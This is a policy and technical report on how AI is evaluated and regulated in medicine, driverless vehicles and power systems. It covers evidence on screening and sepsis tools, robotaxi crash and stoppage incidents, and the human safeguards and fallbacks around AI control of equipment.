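The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 or so would probably have turned up at the next screening, in which case those women were treated earlier because of AI. Others might never have made anyone ill. Doctors call finding such cancers overdiagnosis, and it leads to surgery and drugs that the patient did not need. It would also inflate the table's figure for the share of cancers caught, because a harmless cancer found at screening counts as a success.

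The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* is optimistic about the additional cancers because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Screening is meant to find such tumours, so this view is plausible, but some of them grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors, notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

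Results from routine screening are similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites a study of 463,094 women in Germany, in which radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and called back about the same share of women either way. The study did not assign women at random, so it is weaker evidence than the Swedish trial, MASAI, but it reduces the chance that MASAI's result was specific to its four Swedish clinics.

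### The sepsis model that missed most cases

Hospitals had adopted an earlier AI model much more widely, despite far less evidence. Epic Systems, which sells electronic medical records software, offered customers a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours. Hundreds of US hospitals used it without FDA clearance and with little independent evidence that it worked.

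In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. They measured how well it ranked patients using the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The researchers found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

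At the alarm threshold tested, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67 percent. It still raised an alarm in 6,971 hospital stays, nearly one in five, and only 12 percent of those patients had sepsis. Doctors had already recognised many of the cases it caught. Only 183 of the patients it caught, or 7 percent of all patients with sepsis, had not received antibiotics in time and so might have benefited from the alarm.

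Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to adjust the model before they use it. A lower threshold would have caught more cases but also caused more false alarms, and it could not have changed the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold.

Epic released a revised version in 2022 and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients. In 2024 another Michigan team reported a likely reason for the original model's weakness. The original's AUC was 0.87 for predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 for those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis and 0.53 for those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. In the same year, the FDA authorised its first AI sepsis test, made by Prenosis, through de novo review.

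### Recalls and injuries

IntuitionLabs cites a review of 691 AI devices cleared by the FDA. Manufacturers later recalled 5.8 percent of them, mostly because of software defects. They had cited a randomised trial for only 1.6 percent of the devices and reported what happened to patients' health for fewer than 1 percent.

In a 2025 paper in JAMA Health Forum, Lee and colleagues linked 60 of 950 devices to 182 recalls. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance. Devices whose makers had not reported testing them on patients were more likely to be recalled. This suggests that testing before release would have found some of the faults, but it doesn't prove it, because companies that test thoroughly may also be more careful in other ways. A recall doesn't mean that anyone was hurt, and often the manufacturer just sends out a software update.

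Confirmed injuries are much harder to find. In February 2026 Reuters reported that the FDA had received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and harm involving TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, since its maker added AI to it in 2021. At least 10 people were injured, and the injuries included strokes. But the FDA does not verify such reports before publishing them, and the company that now owns TruDi denied that the AI had caused any injury. TruDi also guides instruments rather than making diagnoses.

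Diagnostic errors are even less likely to appear in these reports. If the software misses a tumour on a scan, the patient may find out two years later, and she and her doctor may not connect the delay with the software. A low number of injury reports is therefore weak evidence that injuries are rare. Congress has asked the FDA to assess whether it has enough legal power to monitor AI devices after release, and in 2025 the agency asked for public comments on how to measure how well these devices perform in use.

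### Trusting the machine too much

People tend to accept a computer's suggestion even when their own judgement or other evidence points the other way, which psychologists call automation bias. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82 to 46 percent.

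The radiologists may have been less careful than usual because these were test scans, so no patient would suffer from a mistake. MASAI also shows that doctors with AI can do better overall despite this bias, if the AI is right often enough. But the experiment is a serious problem for any safety argument that treats the doctor as an independent layer of protection, because the doctor is more likely to fail when the AI does. Training may not solve this. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians who had taken a course in AI literacy.

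A related worry is that doctors who use AI may lose skill. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied this in 2025 at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel during colonoscopy. They compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. All 19 doctors were experienced and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

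The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have caused the fall. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more hurried. The patients may also have been different. The second-period results with AI support these objections. Doctors using AI found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, less than they had found without it three months earlier, even though AI raised the rate from 40.4 to 54.8 percent in a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes. A loss of skill could have lowered the rates both with and without AI, but so could busier clinics or healthier patients.

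Sánchez treats the Polish result as a signal that needs further research, which seems right. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. The study did not measure the effect on trainees who have never worked without AI, which could well be larger.

### Diagnosis without a doctor

Some AI already makes diagnoses on its own. Sánchez describes a trial of a program that checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. Among 900 people, it caught 87.2 percent of cases and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of those without the disease. No specialist checked its answers on the spot, so an ordinary clinic can use it to test patients who might otherwise never see an eye specialist.

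A more controversial proposal is to let AI report normal scans, so that radiologists read only the rest. The main argument for it is the shortage of radiologists, and there is some evidence that it could work. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which AI alone found 98 percent as many breast cancers as two radiologists did, with a confidence interval from 93 to 104 percent. In a Danish study of chest X-rays from 1,529 patients, a program flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal ones. It cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones, so it would have saved radiologists about 8 percent of their reading.

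Automation bias is another argument for letting AI clear scans on its own. If a tired radiologist agrees with nearly everything the AI clears, the second look adds little safety, and the radiologist's time might be better spent on difficult scans.

The main argument against it is that a missed diagnosis would go unnoticed unless the disease later became apparent, because a patient with a normal report goes home. A radiologist who reads a chest X-ray for pneumonia may also spot a broken rib, while a program may detect only what its developers trained it to find. One faulty update could also affect every hospital using the program at once, whereas different radiologists make different mistakes.

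Regular checks would reduce the first problem. If radiologists read a random sample of 3,000 cleared scans and found no missed disease, they could be 95 percent confident, by the 3/*p* rule, that the AI missed disease in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cleared scans. A hospital could do this every few months and still save most of the work. Autonomous reporting is much harder to defend without such checks.

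In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which software from the start-up Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor's approval. The pilot excludes addictive painkillers and drugs for attention disorders, and doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Supporters argue that renewals are mostly routine, and that patients who run out of tablets while waiting for an appointment can become seriously ill. Critics reply that a renewal is also a chance to notice that a patient has become pregnant, has failing kidneys or takes another drug that interacts with the one being renewed. The software has this information only if it is in the records or the patient mentions it.

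The 250 reviews are a sensible start but don't show much. If doctors found no errors, they could rule out an error rate above 1.2 percent, which would still allow more than 1,000 bad renewals in every 100,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the errors are and how often doctors make the same ones.

### Language models

As of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, though several are on the way. In June it gave "breakthrough" status to a program from Aidoc that drafts reports on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). In November Harrison.ai announced the same status for its report-writing software. This status gives a company priority in review but does not allow it to sell the product.

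Such programs are difficult to test because they can produce any text. A conventional scan reader gives a score that researchers can compare with a biopsy, but a drafted report may contain twenty statements, some correct, some wrong but harmless, and one dangerously wrong. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper that proposes testing such devices somewhat as medical schools test doctors, first on set problems and then in the clinic. It also proposes grading risk on two scales: how independently the device acts and how serious a wrong answer would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but wants the FDA to refine them. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments, with conflicting advice.

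There is still little evidence on whether language models help doctors diagnose. Sánchez searched the literature up to August 2026 and found only one eligible randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis. In that trial, doctors worked through written cases, and some of the doctors had access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92 percent.

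GPT-4 dates from 2023 and current models are far more capable, so its score is out of date. The doctors' scores may be more informative. GPT-4 diagnosed better than the doctors did, but having access to it barely improved their scores, perhaps because they ignored answers that differed from their own. The radiologists in the mammography experiment made the opposite mistake of following bad advice. A better model would not necessarily correct either habit, so researchers need to test doctors and models together, on real patients.

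## How are driverless vehicles held to a safety standard, and what happens when they stop?

Nobody checks a driverless car's decisions before it acts on them, as a doctor usually does with the output of diagnostic software, so regulators have to judge whether the driving software is good enough. Britain and the European Union want to do this before the cars carry the public, while the US federal government lets companies release their cars and steps in if they prove dangerous. At least one company's cars seem to crash much less often than human drivers do. But several of the worst robotaxi failures since 2023 involved cars that stopped in a bad place or moved when they should have stayed still.

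### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Under its "self-driving test", the maker must intend a feature of the vehicle to drive it autonomously, and the vehicle must be able to do so safely and legally. The government must judge safety using a statement of safety principles. These principles must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", which is a higher standard than the average driver meets.

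In June 2026, the government proposed ten principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). Under these, a vehicle should, among other things, obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather and respond to instructions from the emergency services. The consultation closed in September. The full set of rules is expected in late 2027, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2026).

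Some people wanted the government to set a number instead, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The Department for Transport rejected this, partly because British trials will be too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target. RAND's figure of 275 million miles comes from the same difficulty. The department proposes to judge how vehicles behave, and the agency that runs Britain's driving tests has adapted its examiners' methods to do this. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for lane-keeping systems. Its benchmark is a driver good enough to start training as an examiner.

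A short driving test works for people because examiners can assume, for example, that anyone who passes would recognise a pedestrian anywhere on the road. They can't assume this about software, and Uber's test car might well have passed such a test on a route where every pedestrian used the crosswalks.

Since May 2026, companies have been able to apply for permits to run commercial passenger services before the full system is in place (Bambridge, 2026, *UK opens door to robotaxis becoming commercial passenger services*). Uber and the British company Wayve launched London's first robotaxi service in September, but *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (Associated Press, 2026) shows a driver with his hands ready to take over. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that the cars have ordinary private hire licences, which require a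 human driver, and that the new permits were still unused.

### The UN and EU rules

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) says manufacturers must show that their systems drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must also have an audited system for managing safety, prove that their simulations are credible, record safety data in the vehicle and keep reporting on performance after release.

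The rules come in two texts because countries belong to different treaties. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists them as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to Regulation 185. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

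The other text has no direct effect on American roads. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in that treaty is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of the rules, or explain in writing why it can't.

Both texts rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in use than on pass/fail tests, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. This is reasonable, since no practical test could show that a car is safe enough. But the rules therefore depend on regulators who can find the flaws in a manufacturer's long safety case, and nobody found the flaws in the one for the Nimrod.

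The EU has had its own approval rules for driverless vehicles since 2022. So far they have allowed at most 1,500 registrations a year for each type of vehicle. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifts this limit first for cars that park themselves at no more than 30 kilometres an hour.

### The United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. These standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, but they do not cover how well software drives. NHTSA acts mostly after release. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and it can investigate defects and order recalls. In a software recall, the company usually updates its cars over the air. In December 2025, for example, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars after some of them drove past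 stopped school buses.

States decide who may operate driverless vehicles on their roads. California requires permits from its motor vehicle department for testing and for public use, and a separate permit from its utilities commission to carry paying passengers. Some other states require much less.

The American approach exposes the public to software that no federal regulator has approved. It has also produced most of the evidence that other countries use, including the crash figures in Britain's consultation.

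### Who answers for the vehicle

When Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Arizona prosecutors did not charge Uber. They charged the woman who was supposed to be supervising the car, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. If a car has no driver, the law has to make someone else responsible.

British law divides responsibility between companies. An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, must make sure the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. If the vehicle travels without anyone on board who could take over, a licensed operator is generally responsible for problems during the journey. If someone on board can take over, the law protects that person from prosecution for most driving offences while the car is driving itself.

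In the United States, how driverless vehicles are held to a safety standard depends on the state. California police had no obvious way to ticket a car without a driver, so from July 2026 a state law lets them send the manufacturer a notice of the traffic violation. The EU's technical rules leave traffic law to each member state. An injured person may also be able to sue the manufacturer for a defect, as with any other product.

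### What happens when a car leaves its approved conditions

Regulators approve a driverless car only for its "operational design domain", the set of conditions in which it is supposed to work. The manufacturer sets these limits, and might choose the streets of one city, by day or night, in anything up to moderate rain. Leaving out snow and fog makes the safety case easier, but the car will then reach its limits more often.

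The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a driverless car to detect when it is about to leave its approved conditions, for example because fog is thickening, and to anticipate this if possible. The car must then perform a "minimal risk manoeuvre", slowing down and stopping in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road. This brings it to a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The car must warn its passengers, other drivers and any remote staff. It may leave this state only after its own checks or a human operator have confirmed that the cause of the stop has gone.

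The same procedure applies if a fault prevents the car from driving properly. The car should normally brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, so stopping would take about 24 metres from 50 kilometres an hour and about 96 metres from 100. It may brake harder after a severe failure.

The rules give little detail on what makes a place safe. A proposed guide to the UN rules, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lists examples including stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking space. These carry very different risks. In April 2026, the engineering organisation SAE proposed requiring cars that leave their approved conditions to aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules (SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026).

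The reporting rules have a similar gap. SAE's *ADS* (2026) points out that the UN text requires manufacturers to report when a vehicle fails to reach the minimal risk condition, but not when it stops in an unsafe place. A car that stopped in the fast lane of a motorway could therefore count as having worked correctly.

### Do robotaxis crash less than people?

The best public evidence comes from Waymo, whose cars carry passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. The Department for Transport cites two studies of these cars.

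| Outcome | Miles driven | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with serious injuries | 56.7 million | 85% |
| Crashes that injured pedestrians | 56.7 million | 92% |
| Crashes that injured cyclists | 56.7 million | 82% |
| Crashes that injured motorcyclists | 56.7 million | 82% |
| Insurance claims for property damage | 25.3 million | 88% |
| Insurance claims for injuries | 25.3 million | 92% |

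Waymo's own researchers produced the first four figures, which run to January 2025. They compared the crashes Waymo reported to NHTSA with human drivers' crashes in the same areas, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers (95 percent confidence interval 87 to 99 percent).

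The insurance figures come from a study by Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re. Waymo's cars had 2 injury claims and 9 property damage claims, while human drivers would be expected to have about 26 and 78 over the same distance. If claims are independent and the human figures are exact, the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction in claims is about 72 to 99 percent for injuries and 78 to 95 percent for property damage. Two injury claims are therefore enough to show a large reduction, but not to measure it precisely.

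Baidu's chief executive also claims that Apollo Go, the company's Chinese robotaxi service, has a safety record about ten times that of human drivers (Gasgoo, *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately*, 2026). By mid-2026, its cars had driven more than 240 million kilometres without anyone at the wheel (FintecDaily, *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启*, 2026). But outsiders can't judge the safety claim without knowing which crashes Baidu counted and which human drivers it used for comparison.

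### Objections to the comparison

Waymo compares its cars with average drivers, but the British legal standard is a careful and competent driver. Using that standard would shrink Waymo's safety advantage, but probably not reverse it. If careful drivers had half as many serious crashes per mile as average drivers, an 85 percent reduction would shrink to 70 percent.

Critics also say that driverless cars drive on easier roads than people do. Waymo's researchers addressed much of this by comparing crashes in the same areas and on the same types of road. They could not match everything, because a company can keep its cars off the road in a storm, while nurses and delivery drivers still have to go out. The insurance study reached a similar conclusion, and it avoids the problem of unreported human crashes because claims don't depend on police reports.

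The objection about deaths is much harder to answer because, at the death rate RAND used, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles. One fatal crash more or less would greatly change the comparison. A large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely but doesn't prove it.

The Department for Transport notes that these results come from one operator and may not apply to others, or to Britain. Outsiders can look up many of Waymo's crashes in NHTSA's data, but the mileage figures come from the company.

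It therefore seems fairly safe to conclude that Waymo's cars injured fewer people than average drivers would have on the same streets. But crash rates don't measure everything that can go wrong. If a robotaxi blocks a junction and delays an ambulance, or if two other cars collide in the queue behind it, the incident may not appear in its crash record.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian while pulling over, a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk. The car had first correctly braked to a stop, and it pulled over only because its software had misclassified the crash. A camera on the car had captured the pedestrian's legs, but the software did not keep track of them as part of a person.

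Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and changed it so that a car would stay in place after a similar crash. California had already suspended the company's permits. Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report to NHTSA that left out the dragging. The possibility of such omissions is a serious weakness in regulation that depends on companies to report their own crashes. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

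The EU's rules might not have prevented the Cruise accident. They require a car involved in a crash to aim to stop and then perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which is roughly what the Cruise car did. The car must not resume normal driving until it is confirmed safe to operate, but its own checks can be enough, and it might pass every check of its brakes, steering and sensors while a person is trapped underneath.

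### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets and blocked traffic. An industry source quoted by FintecDaily said the dead lights had triggered a minimal risk strategy, which made the cars stay where they were.

Waymo gave a different explanation. It said its cars were designed to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights that day. But they sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that the staff fell behind, and the cars waited in the road for answers. Waymo paused the service, then updated the software to give cars information about regional power cuts and make them cross junctions with dead lights more decisively. It also said it would improve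 its emergency procedures.

If Waymo's account is right, the cars could drive well enough, and the problem was a safeguard that worked when one car needed help but not when hundreds did. Suppose 200 cars request help over five minutes, and ten staff each need 30 seconds per request. The staff can answer 100 cars in those five minutes. The other 100 are still waiting, and the last car to request help will wait another five minutes. This is a common-cause failure, because the same power cut that leaves the cars needing help also overloads the staff who provide it.

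### A hundred cars in Wuhan

The largest of these stoppages happened in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. Between 80 and 100 Apollo Go cars stopped on main roads, including two of the city's ring roads, according to *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网. Several drivers ran into the back of stopped cars. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu gives the number as 100 or more and says the police reported no injuries.

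凤凰网 attributes the stoppage to a broken connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered the minimal risk strategy and made the cars stop where they were. This fits a passenger's account that customer service told them there was a network fault. But the police gave only a preliminary finding of a system failure, and FintecDaily reported that as of early September Baidu had not published the cause or its remedy.

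Emergency calls also did not work properly in some cars, 김 (2026) reports in *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태*. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours, and the police had to get the passenger out because neither the SOS button nor the phone in the back of the car brought effective help. Another passenger reached customer service, then opened the door and walked away.

Baidu suspended its service in Wuhan the next day. China also stopped authorising robotaxis for several months but had resumed by late July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). In August the cars returned to some of Wuhan's suburbs.

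A draft of a compulsory Chinese standard, completed in June, would require a car to handle a lost connection or a failure of remote assistance by itself, using a reasonable strategy. Whether the car could simply stop in the middle of a ring road depends on what counts as "reasonable".

Stopping may have been defensible for any one car, but it became much more dangerous when the same fault stopped the whole fleet, because the cars blocked one another's way out and there were too few staff to reach them all.

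### Stop, pull over or carry on

A car with a problem has three main options: it can stop in its lane, move to a safer place, or keep driving. Stopping in the lane looks like the cautious choice, but its risk grows with every minute that the car stays there. Let *r* be the probability per minute that the stopped car leads to an injury, *t* the number of minutes until someone moves it, and *q* the probability that pulling over injures someone. If the roadside is much safer than the lane, pulling over is better when

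*q* < *rt*.

Suppose *r* is 1 in 100,000 per minute on a busy road and staff arrive after 20 minutes. The risk from staying is then about 1 in 5,000. A car with working sensors should pull over, because it might be able to do so with a risk of only 1 in 50,000. If help takes two hours, as it nearly did for the passenger in Wuhan, the risk from staying rises to about 1 in 800.

After a collision, however, staying put can be safer than moving. If there is even a 1 in 100 chance that a person is lying under the car, moving is far riskier than staying for a few minutes. The figures are invented, but they show why a single rule for every emergency is likely to go wrong.

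A sensible default would be for the car to stay still after any contact that might involve a person, until a human has looked at the camera images. After a fault that leaves the steering, brakes and sensors working, the car should normally pull over. If it has only lost its connection and doesn't need it to drive, it could continue slowly to the next safe place. A car that can keep driving after a fault, known as fail-operational, is harder to design because it needs spare computing and sensing on board.

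### What remote staff can do

Remote staff usually advise the car while its software does the driving, because a delay or break in the video link could be disastrous if a person were steering from an office. Under the European Commission's rules, remote staff may ask the car to stop, confirm a manoeuvre that it proposes while stationary, or tell it to move to a better place at no more than 6 kilometres an hour.

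The rules also require cameras that show remote staff the inside and surroundings of the car, and a video link for passengers to call them. Passengers must be able to ask the car to stop, and to get out once it has. These measures might have helped in Wuhan, but only if the connection had kept working. Being able to get out is also of limited use to a passenger on an elevated road with fast traffic on both sides.

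Remote staff are therefore a poor safeguard against failures that affect the connection or the whole fleet. A company can test for such failures before release by cutting the connection to many cars at once on a closed track, and by measuring how long its staff take to respond when every car in a district sends a help request.

Sometimes nobody can fix a stopped car remotely. After fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic, and some ran out of power and had to be towed (The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*). *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that the cars blocked traffic for hours. Such situations may become more common as the service spreads. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026)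 describes cars in 15 US cities that keep encountering situations they aren't prepared to handle.

A company can avoid some of these stops by taking cars off the road early. Waymo tracked a storm approaching the San Francisco Bay Area, reduced its fleet in advance, and paused service at about 11 a.m. on 18 November 2026 as streets flooded. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, one car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down elsewhere in the city.

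## What is AI allowed to control in power plants and grids?

Power companies use AI mostly to forecast and advise. Some let it adjust equipment, but emergency protection relies almost entirely on simple, fixed rules. This arrangement comes mostly from engineering practice, regulators' expectations and the difficulty of showing how often a machine-learning model will fail, and no single law requires it.

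### From forecasts to emergency trips

AI has the least power over equipment when it only makes forecasts. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, lists more accurate forecasts among the uses of machine learning in running and planning grids. If a forecast underestimates demand, staff may still have too few power stations ready. But they can compare the forecast with actual demand all day, and reserve generators cover moderate errors.

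Fault detection gives AI a little more influence, since its alarms can lead staff to repair a machine or take it out of service. EPRI Journal (2025), published by a research institute for the power industry, describes reviewing inspection data from the openings in a reactor's lid as ideal for AI assistance, because analysts need about 90 minutes per opening. According to the agenda in NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*, the manufacturer Westinghouse presented an AI tool for visual inspections in March 2025. But there seems to be no public account from 2025 or 2026 that both names a power station relying on such a tool and gives the tool's error rate.

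AI can also advise control-room staff during live operation. In July 2025, California's grid operator was preparing to pilot Genie, a generative AI program that reads reports of planned equipment outages and analyses their effects on the grid. Engineers at CIGRE, an international association for power grids, studied such tools partly because operators receive too much data.

In closed-loop control, the AI changes the settings itself, measures the result and changes them again. In 2025 the Japanese company Yokogawa announced that several of its AI agents were controlling part of a gas-treatment plant at Fadhili in Saudi Arabia. GE Vernova sells software that uses a learned model to adjust how a gas turbine burns its fuel.

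Direct protection would let a learned model decide when to disconnect equipment in an emergency. There seems to be no public example from 2025 or 2026 of a power company giving a learned model sole authority to do this. IEEE PES PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, from a committee of protection engineers, lists one kind of neural-network fault detection among "emerging applications". In the nuclear industry, ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) finds only limited examples of AI in operation, particularly in support of safety functions. Security software that can reset a controller would indirectly gain similar control over equipment.

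### How AI cools a data centre

The best-known example of closed-loop AI controls the cooling of Google's data centres, which use pumps, chillers and cooling towers much like those in other industrial plants. In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that a program recommending settings for this equipment had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 percent. Staff had to apply those settings themselves, but in August 2018 DeepMind announced a version that changed them directly.

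Every five minutes, this version works through the following steps:

1. It collects readings from thousands of sensors in the data centre and sends them to neural networks in the cloud.
2. The networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use.
3. The program discards combinations that would break a safety limit or whose effects it can't predict confidently, then chooses the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
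4. The data centre's own control system checks the chosen settings against its own limits before applying them.

The operators also restricted the program to a narrower range of settings than the equipment could handle, giving up some savings for safety. They can leave AI mode at any time, which returns the local system to conventional rules. If the AI breaks a safety limit, the system makes the same switch automatically and smoothly, much as in the Simplex design.

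DeepMind reported that the program cut cooling energy by about 12 percent at first and about 30 percent after nine months, as it gathered more data. If cooling takes 10 percent of a data centre's electricity, a 30 percent cut in cooling energy reduces the total by only 3 percent. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane tested a related system at two commercial buildings and reported savings of 9 and 13 percent.

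The 2018 announcement gave no figures for how often the local system had rejected a command or staff had left AI mode. Those figures would be more useful to a safety engineer than the savings. Cooling also tolerates mistakes fairly well, because a poor setting usually wastes electricity for a few minutes before anything overheats, and the operators know a safe alternative. The same design could suit a program that improves a boiler's efficiency but would be much harder to apply to equipment that has to act within a tenth of a second.

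### The December 2025 principles

On 3 December 2025, the American cyber security agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and their partners published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance on AI in industrial plants. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether to use it in the plant at all, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes.

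The agencies say that plants typically use predictive models closest to the machinery and large language models in business systems, often on data copied out of the plant. Language models can invent plausible but false information, so they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The agencies also want staff to learn to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor or their own senses.

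Before buying an AI system, an owner should ask whether an established technology would do the job. The guidance works through a fictional project to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The project's targets include 25 percent less downtime, 15 percent lower maintenance costs, few false alarms, and alerts with enough context for staff to act. Owners should ask suppliers to disclose any AI inside their products and to let the operator switch it off. They should also prefer designs that send data out of the plant without giving the AI a permanent connection back in, because a program with no route to the controls cannot operate equipment itself, although it can still give bad advice.

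Governance means deciding who is responsible for the AI and testing it away from the working plant first, with real controllers connected in later tests. The owner should also decide in advance how far the AI's performance can drop before switching back to non-AI control.

The agencies write that "humans are responsible for functional safety". They advise limiting active control by AI without a person involved, and adding points where a person must intervene if the AI is changing control logic. Logs should record the AI's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can tell them apart from an engineer's. The plant's emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI, and the AI should be able to fail without disrupting critical operations.

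The guidance also covers model drift, the loss of accuracy when a plant changes and its data no longer resemble the training data. At the imaginary gas-fired station, engineers might replace a worn fuel valve with one that lets more gas through at the same setting. A model trained on the old valve would then output settings that let in too much fuel. The agencies recommend safe operating bounds that reveal such changes, and regular updates that the owner tests in simulation before use. This is sensible, but frequent updates bring back the problem that test results apply only to the version tested.

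According to one less cautious passage in the guidance, software safety thresholds can shift over time from fixed set points to anomaly detection. Anomaly detection could catch complicated faults that no single threshold would reveal. But if an owner replaced the fixed limits with it instead of using both, the plant would lose the simple protection that makes AI errors tolerable.

### What nuclear regulators say

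Nuclear regulators have been considering how to assess AI before many plant owners have asked to use it for anything important. In September 2024 the Canadian, British and American regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) published joint principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper, which is not formal guidance, sorts uses of AI by how independently the AI acts and how serious its failure would be.

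| | People can check the output first | Little or no time to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little effect on safety** | More freedom to use AI | AI needs careful upkeep, because people have less time to correct it |
| **Failure could seriously affect safety** | Output needs robust checking, for example when AI helps design safety systems | AI must work properly, or more robust systems must limit the harm |

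The regulators warn that a use of AI may belong in a more serious category than it seems to. In their example, AI analyses maintenance records for a reactor's turbine and recommends skipping some of the work. The turbine then has more unnecessary trips, and each one can cause a reactor trip. Even a program that only gives maintenance advice could therefore reduce nuclear safety, because every reactor trip uses the protection systems, which designers try not to use more than necessary.

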